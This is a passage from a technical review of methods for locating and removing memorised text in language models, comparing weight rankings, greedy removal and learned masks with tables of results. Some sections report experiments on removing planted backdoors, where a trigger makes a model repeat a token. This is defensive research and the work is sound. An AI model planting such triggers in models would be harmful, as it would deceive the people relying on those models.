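| Small language model, noise | 13.06 | 0.00 | perplexity 56.87 | perplexity 70.90 | 53 |
| Small language model, backdoor | 100.00 | 95.12 | perplexity 63.15 | perplexity 105.21 | 531 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 53.47 | 4.36 | perplexity 21.98 | perplexity 32.35 | 7,546 |
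| Pythia 6.9B | 89.31 | 1.39 | perplexity 19.46 | perplexity 34.57 | 36,314 |

Greedy removal clearly missed weights behind the backdoor in the maths model. It left nearly all the recitation in place and hardly affected accuracy. It may have removed too few weights, because the comparison excluded runs that took longer than a particular kind of retraining, which needed about 25 seconds for this model. A longer run might have done better, or it might only have done more damage.

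Greedy removal made both errors on the small language model's backdoor. Recitation fell by less than five percentage points, while perplexity rose by two thirds. The rule for choosing the best run partly explains this result. Sakarvadia and colleagues added the percentage changes in recitation and perplexity, plus a 100-point penalty if recitation was unchanged, and chose the run with the lowest total. Greedy removal's total was about 62 (−5 for recitation and +67 for perplexity), lower than the 100 that a run would have scored by changing neither measure.

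The same rule also shows that Greedy had no much better run among its eligible settings. The rule would have selected a run that removed the backdoor completely even if perplexity had risen by 160%, so no eligible setting achieved that.

Small gradients on text the model predicts with near certainty could explain why Greedy damaged this model while barely weakening the backdoor. They can't be the whole explanation, because Greedy nearly eliminated recitation in Pythia 6.9B, which had also recited most of its target text.

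Over-removal is the main problem in Pythia 6.9B. Recitation fell to 1.39%, the lowest figure for any method on that model, but perplexity rose by 78%, so some of the fall in recitation may come from general damage. Removing the same number of weights at random would probably not have had this effect, since the run removed only 0.001% of them, or about 69,000. The scores evidently identify influential weights, but many of those weights also matter for ordinary text. *Memorization Sinks* describes a substantial trade-off of this kind in all existing methods for removing memorised text after training.

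The Pythia result also comes from a single removal fraction. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried several fractions for the other methods but only 0.001% for Greedy, because it was slow. The run on Pythia 6.9B took ten hours, or about half a second per weight removed. At that rate, removing 1% of the weights would take about 14 months.

Greedy never restores a removed weight, so a run of 69,000 removals also produces a network for every smaller number of removals. Measuring recitation and perplexity every few thousand removals would show whether the recitation disappeared before most of the damage. Sakarvadia and colleagues report only the final figures, so Greedy may have stopped most of the recitation before perplexity reached 34.57.

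### When choices that cannot be undone matter

None of these experiments compares Greedy with a version that can restore weights. The nearest comparison comes from pruning at initialisation, which removes most of a network's weights before training so that training takes less compute. An earlier method, SNIP, scores each weight of the untrained network by $|w_i g_i|$ and removes the lowest-scoring ones all at once.

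de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, developed two versions that work in stages. Iterative SNIP removes some weights, recomputes the scores, and removes more, without restoring any. FORCE also works in stages, but it keeps the original value of every removed weight and continues to compute its gradient. Multiplying the two gives the missing weight a score, and if that score becomes high enough, the weight returns.

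The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after training the pruned networks.

| Method | VGG19, 90% removed | VGG19, 95% removed | ResNet50, 90% removed | ResNet50, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, all at once | 68.5 | 63.8 | 61.5 | 44.3 |
| Iterative SNIP | 69.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 54.7 |
| FORCE | 70.2 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 59.0 |
| Random removal | 64.2 | 56.6 | 64.6 | 57.2 |

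Letting weights return made almost no difference on VGG19 but added 4.3 points on ResNet50 when only 5% of the weights remained. Even there, FORCE beat random removal by less than two points. Iterative SNIP is more likely to find a good mask with only a few stages, because FORCE needs time to settle. Iterative SNIP also did better on MobileNet, a much smaller network, at high levels of removal.

Some of the apparent benefit of recomputing comes from using more data. With 99% of the weights removed from a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, SNIP scores from a single batch led to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Averaging the scores over many batches raised this to almost 90% without any recomputing. Pruning in stages became essential only at more extreme levels, such as 99.9% removed, where methods that pruned all at once fell to about 10% accuracy and both staged methods stayed above 80%.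 The amount of data matters for Greedy because it chooses each weight from a single batch and can't reverse that choice, even if the next batch would lead to a different one.

At more moderate levels of pruning, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* that running SNIP in 100 stages made no meaningful difference to accuracy on their four main networks. It helped a small network for recognising handwritten digits, but only when very few weights remained.

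They also shuffled each mask within its layers, so that each layer lost as many weights as before but at random positions. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for both ordinary SNIP and the staged version. So on these untrained networks, the selection helped only by setting how many weights to remove from each layer, and the choice of individual weights added nothing. FORCE's advantage on ResNet50 could have the same source, in which case it is little evidence about choosing individual weights. The shuffle would also be a way to check localisation with little compute. If a recitation stops just as reliably after the mask is shuffled, the method has found a sensitive layer and not a particular set of weights.

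Restoring weights is useful mainly when removing one weight changes the importance of others. The pruning results suggest that these interactions matter most when very little of the network remains, so they seem less of a concern for localisation, which keeps most of the network.

Pruning removes the weights that seem least important, to disturb the network as little as possible at each step. Localisation instead removes the weights that seem most important to a behaviour, and each removal may change the remaining scores much more. Greedy removal may also make its first choices, which are permanent, with the weakest evidence, because gradients on a memorised passage usually start small and tend to grow as the model's recitation weakens.

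Retraining the selected weights instead of setting them to zero can reduce the harm from a bad choice. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* proposes identifying the critical weights and then retraining only those, so a weight selected by mistake can keep a useful value. This is a safer way to remove a memory, but it doesn't test what the network can do without those weights.

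Greedy removal could borrow from FORCE and still keep that test. It already computes a gradient for every weight at each step, including those it has set to zero. If it also stored the original values of the removed weights, it could estimate the effect of restoring each one. It could then restore a weight it removed early and remove a better candidate instead.

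## Learned masks

Learning a mask allows removed weights to be restored, which greedy removal never does. Gradient descent adjusts a score for every weight while the weights themselves stay frozen, so a removed weight can return with its original value if its score changes enough.

Gradient descent can't learn a mask directly because each weight is either removed or kept. Suppose the method removes the $K$ weights with the highest scores. Raising one score from 0.31 to 0.32 usually leaves the same weights in the top $K$, so the loss stays the same and the gradient for that score is zero. When the weight does enter the top $K$, the loss jumps, and the gradient is undefined there. Researchers commonly supply a usable gradient in one of two ways.

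### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator calculates the loss using a yes-or-no mask, and the gradient as if each yes-or-no value were equal to its score. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton.

Let $r_i$ be 1 if the method removes weight $w_i$ and 0 if it keeps it, so the mask entry is $1-r_i$. On the forward pass, $r_i$ is 1 for the $K$ weights with the highest scores $s_i$. On the backward pass, the estimator treats $r_i$ as equal to $s_i$, which gives

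$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial r_i}=-w_i\tilde g_i .$$

Here $\tilde g_i$ is the gradient of the target loss at position $i$ in the damaged network. To make the recitation less probable, the method moves each score in the direction that raises the loss, with step size $\eta$:

$$s_i\leftarrow s_i-\eta\,w_i\tilde g_i .$$

The quantity $-w_i\tilde g_i$ is the first-order importance score from earlier, computed with the currently selected weights removed. A learned score is therefore a random starting value plus a running total of these importance scores, each computed with a different set of weights removed.

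Suppose an output is the sum of three weights, $y=0.2+0.9-0.1=1$, and the target loss is $(y-1)^2$. The method can remove only one weight, and its random starting scores select 0.2. Removing that weight gives $y=0.8$ and a loss of 0.04, and the gradient is $2(0.8-1)=-0.4$ for every weight. With a step size of 1, the update is as follows.

| Weight | Starting score | Change ($-w_i\tilde g_i$) | New score |
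|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | +0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | +0.36 | 0.76 |
| −0.1 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

The method now restores the 0.2 weight and removes the 0.9 weight, which raises the loss to 0.81, the highest that removing one weight can achieve. A one-off first-order ranking could not have distinguished the weights, because the intact network is at its minimum loss and every gradient is zero. Removing the 0.2 weight produced the nonzero gradient that led the method to the 0.9 weight.

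Some theory supports such swaps. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, used this estimator to choose which connections to keep in untrained networks. They proved that when one connection into a neuron replaces another and nothing else changes, the loss on that batch moves in the intended direction, as long as the loss is smooth enough. But the proof leaves out second-order terms, which include interactions between weights, and a single update to a large model may swap thousands of weights.

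The gradient is also biased, meaning it is wrong on average. According to the 2013 paper, it is guaranteed to have the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not for more layers. Language models have dozens of layers, so the case for using the estimator on them is based on experiments.

It doesn't solve the problem of redundant weights either. In the earlier example of two weights of 1.5, the gradient appears only when both are missing. If random starting scores remove 10% of a layer, they remove both weights in a given pair only about 1% of the time.

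### Random gates

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) replaces each yes-or-no choice with a random gate that is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also fall in between. The gate usually changes smoothly with an adjustable number, $a_i$, so $a_i$ can be learned using ordinary gradients.

Let $z_i$ be the share of weight $w_i$ that the method removes. For each gate, it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

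$$q_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u_i-\ln(1-u_i)+a_i}{\beta}\right),\qquad z_i=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;(\zeta-\gamma)q_i+\gamma)\bigr).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly, to run from $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Louizos and colleagues illustrate this "hard concrete" distribution with $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$. With those settings and $a_i=0$, a gate is exactly 0 about 23% of the time and exactly 1 equally often.

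The probability that a gate is above zero has a simple formula, so adding it up over all the gates gives the expected number of selected weights. The method can then penalise that number directly:

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_T\bigr]-\lambda\sum_i\sigma\!\left(a_i-\beta\ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

Louizos and colleagues wanted smaller networks, so their gates mark the weights to keep, and their penalty counts the weights kept. For localisation, the gates can instead mark the weights to remove, as they do here.

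In the three-weight example, suppose every $a_i$ is 0 and every $u_i$ happens to be 0.5. Each gate then removes half its weight, so $y=0.5$ and the slope of the loss with respect to $y$ is −1. Removing slightly more of a weight changes the loss at a rate equal to that weight. Raising $a_i$ opens its gate at a rate of $(\zeta-\gamma)q_i(1-q_i)/\beta=0.6$ and increases the penalty at a rate of 0.178. With $\lambda$ and the step size both at 1, the new values are

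$$\begin{aligned}
a_1&=0.6(0.2)-0.178=-0.058,\\
a_2&=0.6(0.9)-0.178=0.362,\\
a_3&=0.6(-0.1)-0.178=-0.238.
\end{aligned}$$

Only the gate for the weight of 0.9 moves towards removal. Removing the weight of 0.2 would also raise the target loss, but by less than the penalty.

Louizos and colleagues object to the straight-through estimator because it is biased. Their own gradients are correct on average for a network in which many weights are partly removed at random, but that network can differ from the one the experimenter finally tests. Even with the randomness switched off at the end, a gate with these settings is exactly 0 only if $a_i$ is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 only if it is above about 2.4, so the experimenter has to decide what to do with the gates in between.

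Randomness does help when weights are redundant. With both gates at $a_i=0$, more than a fifth of draws would shrink the two weights of 1.5 enough to give at least one gate a useful gradient. But starting every gate in a large network half open would probably ruin its output, and starting them nearly closed makes such draws rarer.

The two updates still have a similar form, as Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) point out in *Movement Pruning*. Leaving the penalty aside, the hard-concrete update is the straight-through update multiplied by the rate at which the gate opens. That rate was 0.6 in the example and is zero for a gate that has hit either limit.

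### Subnet and BalancedSubnet

To remove memorised text from language models, Sakarvadia and colleagues adapted the procedure of Ramanujan and colleagues. Their method Subnet first gives every weight a random score. For each memorised sequence, it restores the original weights, sets the top-scoring ones in each layer to zero, computes the loss on the sequence, and updates the scores with the straight-through estimator. It goes through all the sequences 1, 10 or 20 times, depending on the setting.

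Sakarvadia and colleagues describe Subnet as maximising the loss on the memorised sequences. An ordinary optimiser minimises the loss, so it would need a minus sign in front of the loss to do this. The minus sign appears in their printed pseudocode for BalancedSubnet but not for Subnet.

BalancedSubnet adds a retain set of other sequences. With a setting $c$ between 0 and 1, it minimises

$$J=-(1-c)\,L_T+c\,L_R ,$$

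and the update to each score becomes

$$s_i\leftarrow s_i-\eta\,w_i\bigl[(1-c)\,\tilde g_i^{\,T}-c\,\tilde g_i^{\,R}\bigr],$$

where the two gradients come from the target and retain losses. A score rises only if removing the weight would harm the recitation by enough to justify the harm to everything else. With $c=0.5$ the two kinds of harm count equally. With $c=0.9$, the highest value tried, a removal that raises the target loss by 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the retain loss by less than about 0.11.

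Unlike the greedy score, this update keeps the size of the weight and the sign. Among the five invented weights in the greedy removal table, it would favour the one that supports only the recitation. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that BalancedSubnet gave the best overall balance between removing memorised text and preserving performance.

Neither procedure does much to avoid removing unrelated weights. If a weight affects neither the recitation nor the retain set, both its gradients are zero and it keeps its random starting score. If that score is high, the weight stays selected until enough others score higher. The number of weights to remove is also fixed in advance, with no penalty for choosing a large number. In the Pythia models, Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed roughly 2–10% of the weights, while most other methods that select single weights removed less than 0.01%. In the larger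 model, 2% is about 138 million weights.

Basing the starting scores on the trained weights, instead of drawing them at random, could reduce the role of chance. *Ex uno plures* (2021) does this when applying the procedure of Ramanujan and colleagues to trained networks.

Selecting weights layer by layer can also remove too many. Sakarvadia and colleagues attribute part of BalancedSubnet's success to comparing weights across the whole model, but both printed procedures select the top weights within each layer. If the code does the same, every layer loses some weights, even one that plays no part in the recitation.

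Another problem is that the target loss has no upper limit. Once removal has reduced the probability of a recitation to 0.1%, reducing it further to 0.0001% makes almost no practical difference, but it raises the loss by another 6.9, so the objective still rewards the extra damage.

### Removing a handful of facts

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gave the suppression part of their objective a natural end point and penalized larger selections of weights. They wanted to remove small groups of related facts, such as that a cafe is a type of restaurant, from four sizes of GPT-2, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. Each group contained 11 to 40 facts from WordNet or ConceptNet, two databases of relations between words and concepts. The mask covered the main weight matrices in the upper half of each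 model's layers.

Their mask combines both techniques. A random draw gives each weight a soft score, the method selects the weight if that score is above 0.5, and the straight-through estimator passes the gradient back to the soft score. The objective has three parts:

- Suppression makes the damaged model's prediction for the missing word in a target fact as close as possible to a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary.
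- Maintenance keeps its predictions close to the original model's, both for other facts and for ordinary text from Wikipedia.
- Sparsity penalises the average probability of selecting a weight.

Written out, with $f$ for the original model's predictions, $f_r$ for the damaged model's and $U$ for the uniform guess, the method minimises

$$\lambda_1 D(U\,\|\,f_r)_{\text{target}}+\lambda_2 D(f\,\|\,f_r)_{\text{facts}}+\lambda_3 D(f\,\|\,f_r)_{\text{text}}+\frac{\lambda_4}{N}\sum_i\sigma(\ell_i).$$

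$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. $N$ is the number of weights under the mask, and $\ell_i$ is the adjustable number from which the score of weight $i$ is computed. Once the model's predictions on the target facts are uniform, the first term is zero, and damaging the model further cannot reduce it.

The next table gives the average change in perplexity for GPT-2 small on the WordNet facts. The original perplexities were 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on other facts and 37.7 on ordinary text.

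| Selection | Removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, single weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random, single weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned, whole neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random, whole neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The mask over single weights suppressed the target facts and left almost everything else unchanged. It also worked on phrasings not used in training, and on three groups of facts in each of the larger models. Learned masks over neurons damaged other facts more than random masks did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that a neuron often serves several purposes, so the method can't remove one without affecting the others.

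These results don't show that learning a mask is better than ranking, because the main comparison was with random selections of the same size. A good first-order ranking would also beat a random selection. The selection also still contains many weights. In GPT-2 small, it was about 600,000 weights, or 1.4% of those under the mask, for a group of at most 19 WordNet facts.

Bayazit and colleagues also dropped one part of the objective at a time. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the results are useful evidence about retain sets. The figures are again changes in perplexity for GPT-2 small, averaged over three groups of facts.

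| Objective | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| No suppression | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| No maintenance of other facts | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| No maintenance of ordinary text | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the term for other facts, the mask badly damaged the model's knowledge of them, while its perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. So a retain set protects only the behaviour it covers, and a model can score well on Wikipedia text even when the mask has removed far too much.

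Running the search again with a different random seed selected mostly different weights. For the same group of facts, two masks shared only 3–4% of all the weights that either selected, compared with about 0.7% for two random selections of the same size. Removing only the weights common to three masks raised perplexity on the target facts by 7.9, compared with 379 for a typical single mask. Removing every weight that any of the three selected raised it by 1,984, but also raised perplexity on other facts by 45.

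Many different selections of weights can therefore suppress the same facts, and each leaves out weights that another run would have chosen. Some of these omitted weights may help produce the facts, while others may be irrelevant ones that the other run happened to include.

Bayazit and colleagues then tested whether training could restore the facts. They removed the weights behind facts relevant to a set of common-sense questions and trained the damaged model to answer such questions. When they trained only the final part of the model, accuracy on the affected questions was 14.4 percentage points lower than for an undamaged model with the same training. The gap was 3.6 points when they trained all the weights. The smaller gap could mean that the model relearned the facts or found another way to use what remained.

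### Where the two families meet

Sakarvadia and colleagues class Subnet as optimisation-based and Hard Concrete and Slimming as threshold-based, although all three train a mask. They took Hard Concrete and Slimming from Chang and colleagues, who used them to look for memorised text at the level of neurons.

The steps after training help explain the classification of Hard Concrete. *Memorization Sinks*, which follows the same procedure, trains the gates for 1,000 to 4,000 steps, sorts the neurons in each layer by gate value, and removes a fixed share from the top. Training produces a ranking, and a separate cut-off turns it into a mask, so the final mask may be one that did not occur during training.

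Movement pruning is even harder to place. Sanh and colleagues developed it to shrink BERT, a Google language model, while training it for a particular task. Each weight's score is

$$S_i=-\alpha\sum_t w_i^{(t)}g_i^{(t)},$$

with one term for each training step $t$, and the method keeps only the highest-scoring weights. A score grows when training moves its weight away from zero and falls when the weight shrinks. It is the same running total of importance scores as in the straight-through update, and weights can return. But the weights themselves change during training, so movement pruning can't show where the original model kept a behaviour.

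Movement pruning, which uses scores gathered during training, reached 76.3 on a question-answering test with 3% of BERT's weights left, compared with 54.5 for keeping the largest weights and 88.1 for the full model. With more than 70% left, keeping the largest weights did better. As with the earlier pruning results, it is unclear how far this applies to localisation.

The table compares the methods by what they do, without the family names.

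| Method | Weights missing during scoring | Can a weight return? | Retain term | How the final choice is made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off ranking | None | No | Optional | Top $K$ |
| Greedy removal | All those removed so far | No | Yes | Top weight, repeatedly |
| Hard Concrete | A random, often partial selection | Yes | No | Ranking after training |
| Subnet | The current top $K$ | Yes | No | Top $K$ at every step |
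| BalancedSubnet | The current top $K$ | Yes | Yes | Top $K$ at every step |
| Bayazit and colleagues | A random selection | Yes | Yes | Cut-off of 0.5, with a size penalty |

It matters whether a method computes its scores while weights are missing, as greedy removal and the learned masks do. The retain term matters at least as much, judging by what happened when Bayazit and colleagues left out parts of it. A ranking method can include a retain term too.

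The method used to make the mask binary determines whether each layer must lose a fixed share of its weights and whether the mask used in training is the same as the final one. Sanh and colleagues tested a version of movement pruning that replaced the fixed share with a cut-off score and a penalty. With 3% of the weights left, this version scored 79.9 on the question-answering test, compared with 76.3 for the fixed-share version. The gap is smaller than the one between movement pruning and keeping the largest weights, but it is large enough to affect a close comparison between a learned mask and a ranking.

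### Behaviour spread across weights

All these methods assume that removing a behaviour means setting particular weights to zero. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, object that masks with entries between 0 and 1 favour mechanisms that align with single weights or neurons, and that there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to produce such mechanisms. Training adjusts all the weights together, so one mechanism may make up a small part of many weights across several layers.

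Suppose two weights, 3 and 1, are each the sum of contributions from two mechanisms. The first contributes 2 and −1, and the second contributes 1 and 2. Removing only the first mechanism should leave weights of 1 and 2. A yes-or-no mask can't do this, because it can only keep each weight or set it to zero. A soft mask, which multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, can't either, because the second weight has to grow from 1 to 2.

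Braun and colleagues propose splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They train the components so that each is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. In three small networks built with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms with only small errors. But it often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer, and they had not yet scaled it to realistic models.

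The objection applies equally to rankings, which are also used to set individual weights to zero, so it gives no reason to prefer either family of methods. Masks can still suppress a behaviour, because damaging enough of a mechanism can stop it from working. But if a fact is spread thinly over many weights, many different masks could do that damage, and a search might return a different one each time. Bayazit and colleagues found low overlap between their masks, which fits this explanation, though redundant weights or an unreliable search could also produce it.

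## Removing memorised text: the two families compared

Sakarvadia and colleagues compared learned masks with rankings on the same models and memorised text. They tested eleven removal methods and measured how much each model still recited word for word, how well it handled other text, and how long the removal took. BalancedSubnet performed best, and they list learning the mask among the reasons. Their results are much stronger evidence that BalancedSubnet works well than that learning the mask helps explain why.

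Five of the methods remove whole neurons, without a retain set:

- Zero deletes each neuron in turn and scores it by how much the loss on the memorised text rises.
- Act scores a neuron by how active it is on the memorised text, multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights.
- Integrated gradients (IG) adds up each neuron's gradients as activity rises from zero to its normal level.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete each train a mask over neurons, then rank the neurons by their mask values.

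The other six methods remove individual weights. They are Greedy, Subnet, BalancedSubnet, Durable, Durable-agg and SOU. Durable removes the weights with the largest gradients in each layer, Durable-agg does the same across the whole model, and SOU uses a second-order score. Only Greedy and BalancedSubnet use a retain set.

### Planted noise and backdoors

Eight of the eleven methods completely stopped the small language model from reciting the planted noise. BalancedSubnet did the least damage, raising perplexity from 56.87 to 57.18, but Zero did almost as little, raising it to 57.29, even though it scores neurons one at a time. The gap was wider in the small maths model, where BalancedSubnet left 0.06% of the noise with accuracy at 96.1%, while Durable left 0.8% with accuracy at 94.3%.

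Backdoors separated the methods much more. The table leaves out Greedy, which failed on both.

| Method | Maths: recited (%) | Maths: accuracy (%) | Language: recited (%) | Language: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.50 | 96.97 | 100.00 | 63.15 |
| Zero | 99.46 | 96.98 | 100.00 | 63.03 |
| Act | 0.00 | 96.36 | 100.00 | 63.24 |
| IG | 0.00 | 95.50 | 100.00 | 63.08 |
| Slimming | 25.25 | 95.98 | 100.00 | 63.03 |
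| Hard Concrete | 0.16 | 96.94 | 100.00 | 62.99 |
| SOU | 49.14 | 76.11 | 100.00 | 63.13 |
| Durable | 28.03 | 85.83 | 93.50 | 189.96 |
| Durable-agg | 24.69 | 86.18 | 100.00 | 612.46 |
| Subnet | 1.10 | 61.63 | 96.83 | 109.78 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.00 | 96.79 | 0.00 | 71.86 |

Some simple methods worked in the maths model. Act removed the backdoor completely and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 for BalancedSubnet. Subnet nearly removed it, but accuracy fell to 62%.

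Only BalancedSubnet removed the backdoor from the language model. The neuron methods and SOU left recitation and perplexity almost unchanged. Durable and Durable-agg gave worse results than leaving the model unchanged, by the criterion used to choose the best run. A run with no effect would have been chosen over either result, so even the lightest cut tried, 0.001% of the weights (about 70), probably removed weights that were essential to the model's performance.

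Subnet also failed on this backdoor, leaving 97% of it in place and raising perplexity by 74%. BalancedSubnet is essentially Subnet with a retain term, so learning a mask was not enough by itself. The retain term adds one more number to vary, so BalancedSubnet's search included three times as many settings, but the extra search alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

A backdoor is an odd kind of memory, though, because the model learns a rule, which is to repeat one token after the trigger. In the maths models, Sakarvadia and colleagues tested this rule on sequences held out of training. A method that removes such a rule may not remove stored passages.

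BalancedSubnet was also slow on the language backdoor, taking 15 minutes, while Act took a fifth of a second but had no effect. Further training on ordinary text removed the backdoor too and even lowered perplexity to 57.59, but it took an hour and does not show where the backdoor was.

### Passages from ordinary training

The Pythia models are a more realistic test because they memorised their text in ordinary training. For each model, Sakarvadia and colleagues used 505 passages that Chang and colleagues had collected. They counted a passage as recited only if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 40 exactly. The smaller model, with 2.8 billion weights, did this for 270 of the 505 passages before any removal. Zero, IG and SOU needed too much time or memory for models of this size.

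The table gives the results for Pythia 2.8B, again without Greedy, along with the number of settings in each method's search.

| Method | Learned mask? | Retain set? | Settings | Recited (%) | Perplexity | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 53.47 | 21.98 | – |
| BalancedSubnet | Yes | Yes | 72 | 9.11 | 23.02 | 89 |
| Subnet | Yes | No | 24 | 9.90 | 30.08 | 173 |
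| Hard Concrete | Yes | No | 18 | 8.71 | 31.75 | 18 |
| Slimming | Yes | No | 18 | 31.88 | 23.22 | 2 |
| Act | No | No | 5 | 8.91 | 27.90 | 8 |
| Durable | No | No | 6 | 6.93 | 35.49 | 5 |
| Durable-agg | No | No | 6 | 4.95 | 48.00 | 231 |

BalancedSubnet and Act removed almost the same amount of recitation, leaving 46 and 45 passages respectively, but BalancedSubnet did much less damage to other text. Subnet, a mask learned without a retain set, did worse on both measures than Act, a simple ranking by activity that doesn't use gradients.

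The rule for choosing each method's best run adds the percentage changes in recitation and perplexity. The same total can also rank the methods, with the lowest being best. On Pythia 2.8B, BalancedSubnet scores −78, Act −56, Subnet −45, Hard Concrete −39, Slimming −35 and Durable −26. On Pythia 6.9B, BalancedSubnet scores −76, Act −61, Hard Concrete −46, Subnet −45, Slimming −32 and Durable −23.

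Act therefore came second on both models, ahead of all three masks learned without a retain set. Durable, also a ranking, did worse than all three, so rankings aren't better in general. The choice of score seems to matter as much as whether the method ranks or learns.

Subnet and Durable give the closest comparison for judging the effect of learning, since both remove single weights layer by layer and neither has a retain set. On Pythia 6.9B, Subnet did better on both measures, with 3.2% recited and a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 6.1% and 33.1 for Durable. On the smaller Pythia model, Subnet did less damage but left more recitation. On noise in the small models, recitation was similar and Durable did slightly less damage. Learning seems to help modestly in larger models, though Subnet also had four times as many settings to choose from and removed far more weights.

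### The missing comparison

Sakarvadia and colleagues give six reasons for BalancedSubnet's success. It selects individual weights for removal but doesn't remove them one at a time, uses gradients, compares weights across the whole model, learns its mask and uses a retain set. Most of the other methods differ from it in several of these ways at once.

Only the comparison between BalancedSubnet and Subnet isolates the effect of the retain set. On Pythia 2.8B, adding the retain set lowered perplexity from 30.08 to 23.02, while recitation stayed about the same. That accounts for all of BalancedSubnet's lead over Act, because the learned mask did worse than Act without the retain set.

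Isolating the effect of learning would require comparing BalancedSubnet with a method that ranks individual weights once, using a retain set. Orgad and colleagues used such a ranking to study harmful responses, but none of the eleven methods compared here does this. Greedy uses a retain set but removes weights one at a time. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that BalancedSubnet's lead comes mostly from its retain set and that learning contributes little.

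Another problem is that BalancedSubnet was run with 72 settings, on the Pythia models as well as the small ones, while Act was run with five. The best of 72 runs will usually beat the best of five even if the methods are equally good. Act's settings removed 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the neurons, so its best trade-off could lie in the wide gap between 1% and 5%. Sakarvadia and colleagues also plotted every reasonably good run. BalancedSubnet's runs cluster most densely near the ideal of no recitation and no damage, but it also had more runs to plot.

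### Finding the neurons behind one text

Chang and colleagues compared learned masks and rankings on more equal terms. Their five methods (Hard Concrete, Slimming, Zero, IG and Act) all select the same number of neurons, and none uses a retain set. Sakarvadia and colleagues later used the same five neuron methods.

The injection test used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, a fresh copy of the model was trained until it had memorised the sentence almost perfectly, with changes allowed only to the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons. Each method was then used to try to find those neurons.

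The table shows the percentage of planted neurons each method found when the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select 0.5%.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 93.7 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| Slimming | 94.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| Zero | 90.9 | 31.9 | 26.6 | – |
| IG | 84.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Act | 51.5 | 30.6 | 52.5 | 59.5 |
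| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In all four models, the learned masks found more planted neurons than any ranking did, by a wide margin in the three larger ones. Chang and colleagues attribute this to learning to mask many neurons together, while the other methods consider each neuron separately. Zero's results give some support to that explanation, because Zero measures the exact effect of deleting each neuron, so its poor results in the larger models can't come from a bad estimate of that effect.

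In Pythia 6.9B, when the methods could select only as many neurons as the planted sentence occupied, more than half of the neurons the masks selected were still wrong. Hard Concrete found 46% of the sentence's neurons and Slimming 49%, compared with 34% for Act and 29% for IG. Some of these errors may be unavoidable because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, a planted sentence might not need every neuron that was trained on it.

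Planting also differs from ordinary memorisation. Boglioni and colleagues point out that the training on each new sentence included no ordinary text to balance it. Their own method mixes planted facts with general text.

Chang and colleagues' deletion test uses text that the models memorised during pretraining. It removes the neurons selected for one passage at a time and measures accuracy, the percentage of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. Accuracy on the other memorised passages shows whether the selected neurons are specific to that passage. These are the changes in accuracy for Pythia 6.9B, in percentage points.

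| Method | Neurons removed | Target passage | Other memorised passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 | +0.16 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.5% | −57.7 | −14.7 | +0.52 |
| Slimming | 0.5% | −48.7 | −11.3 | +0.58 |
| IG | 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 | +0.37 |
| Act | 0.5% | −26.8 | −8.1 | +0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.02 |

Hard Concrete erased the most, but it also did the most harm to other memorised passages. Comparing methods at a similar level of erasure is fairer. Removing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete affected the target about as much as removing 0.5% with IG, and affected other passages slightly less. In the same comparison on Pythia 2.8B, IG did less harm to other passages, which lost 2.1 points with IG and 3.7 with Hard Concrete. So the learned masks needed about a fifth as many neurons for the same erasure, but they didn't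 consistently do less harm to other passages.

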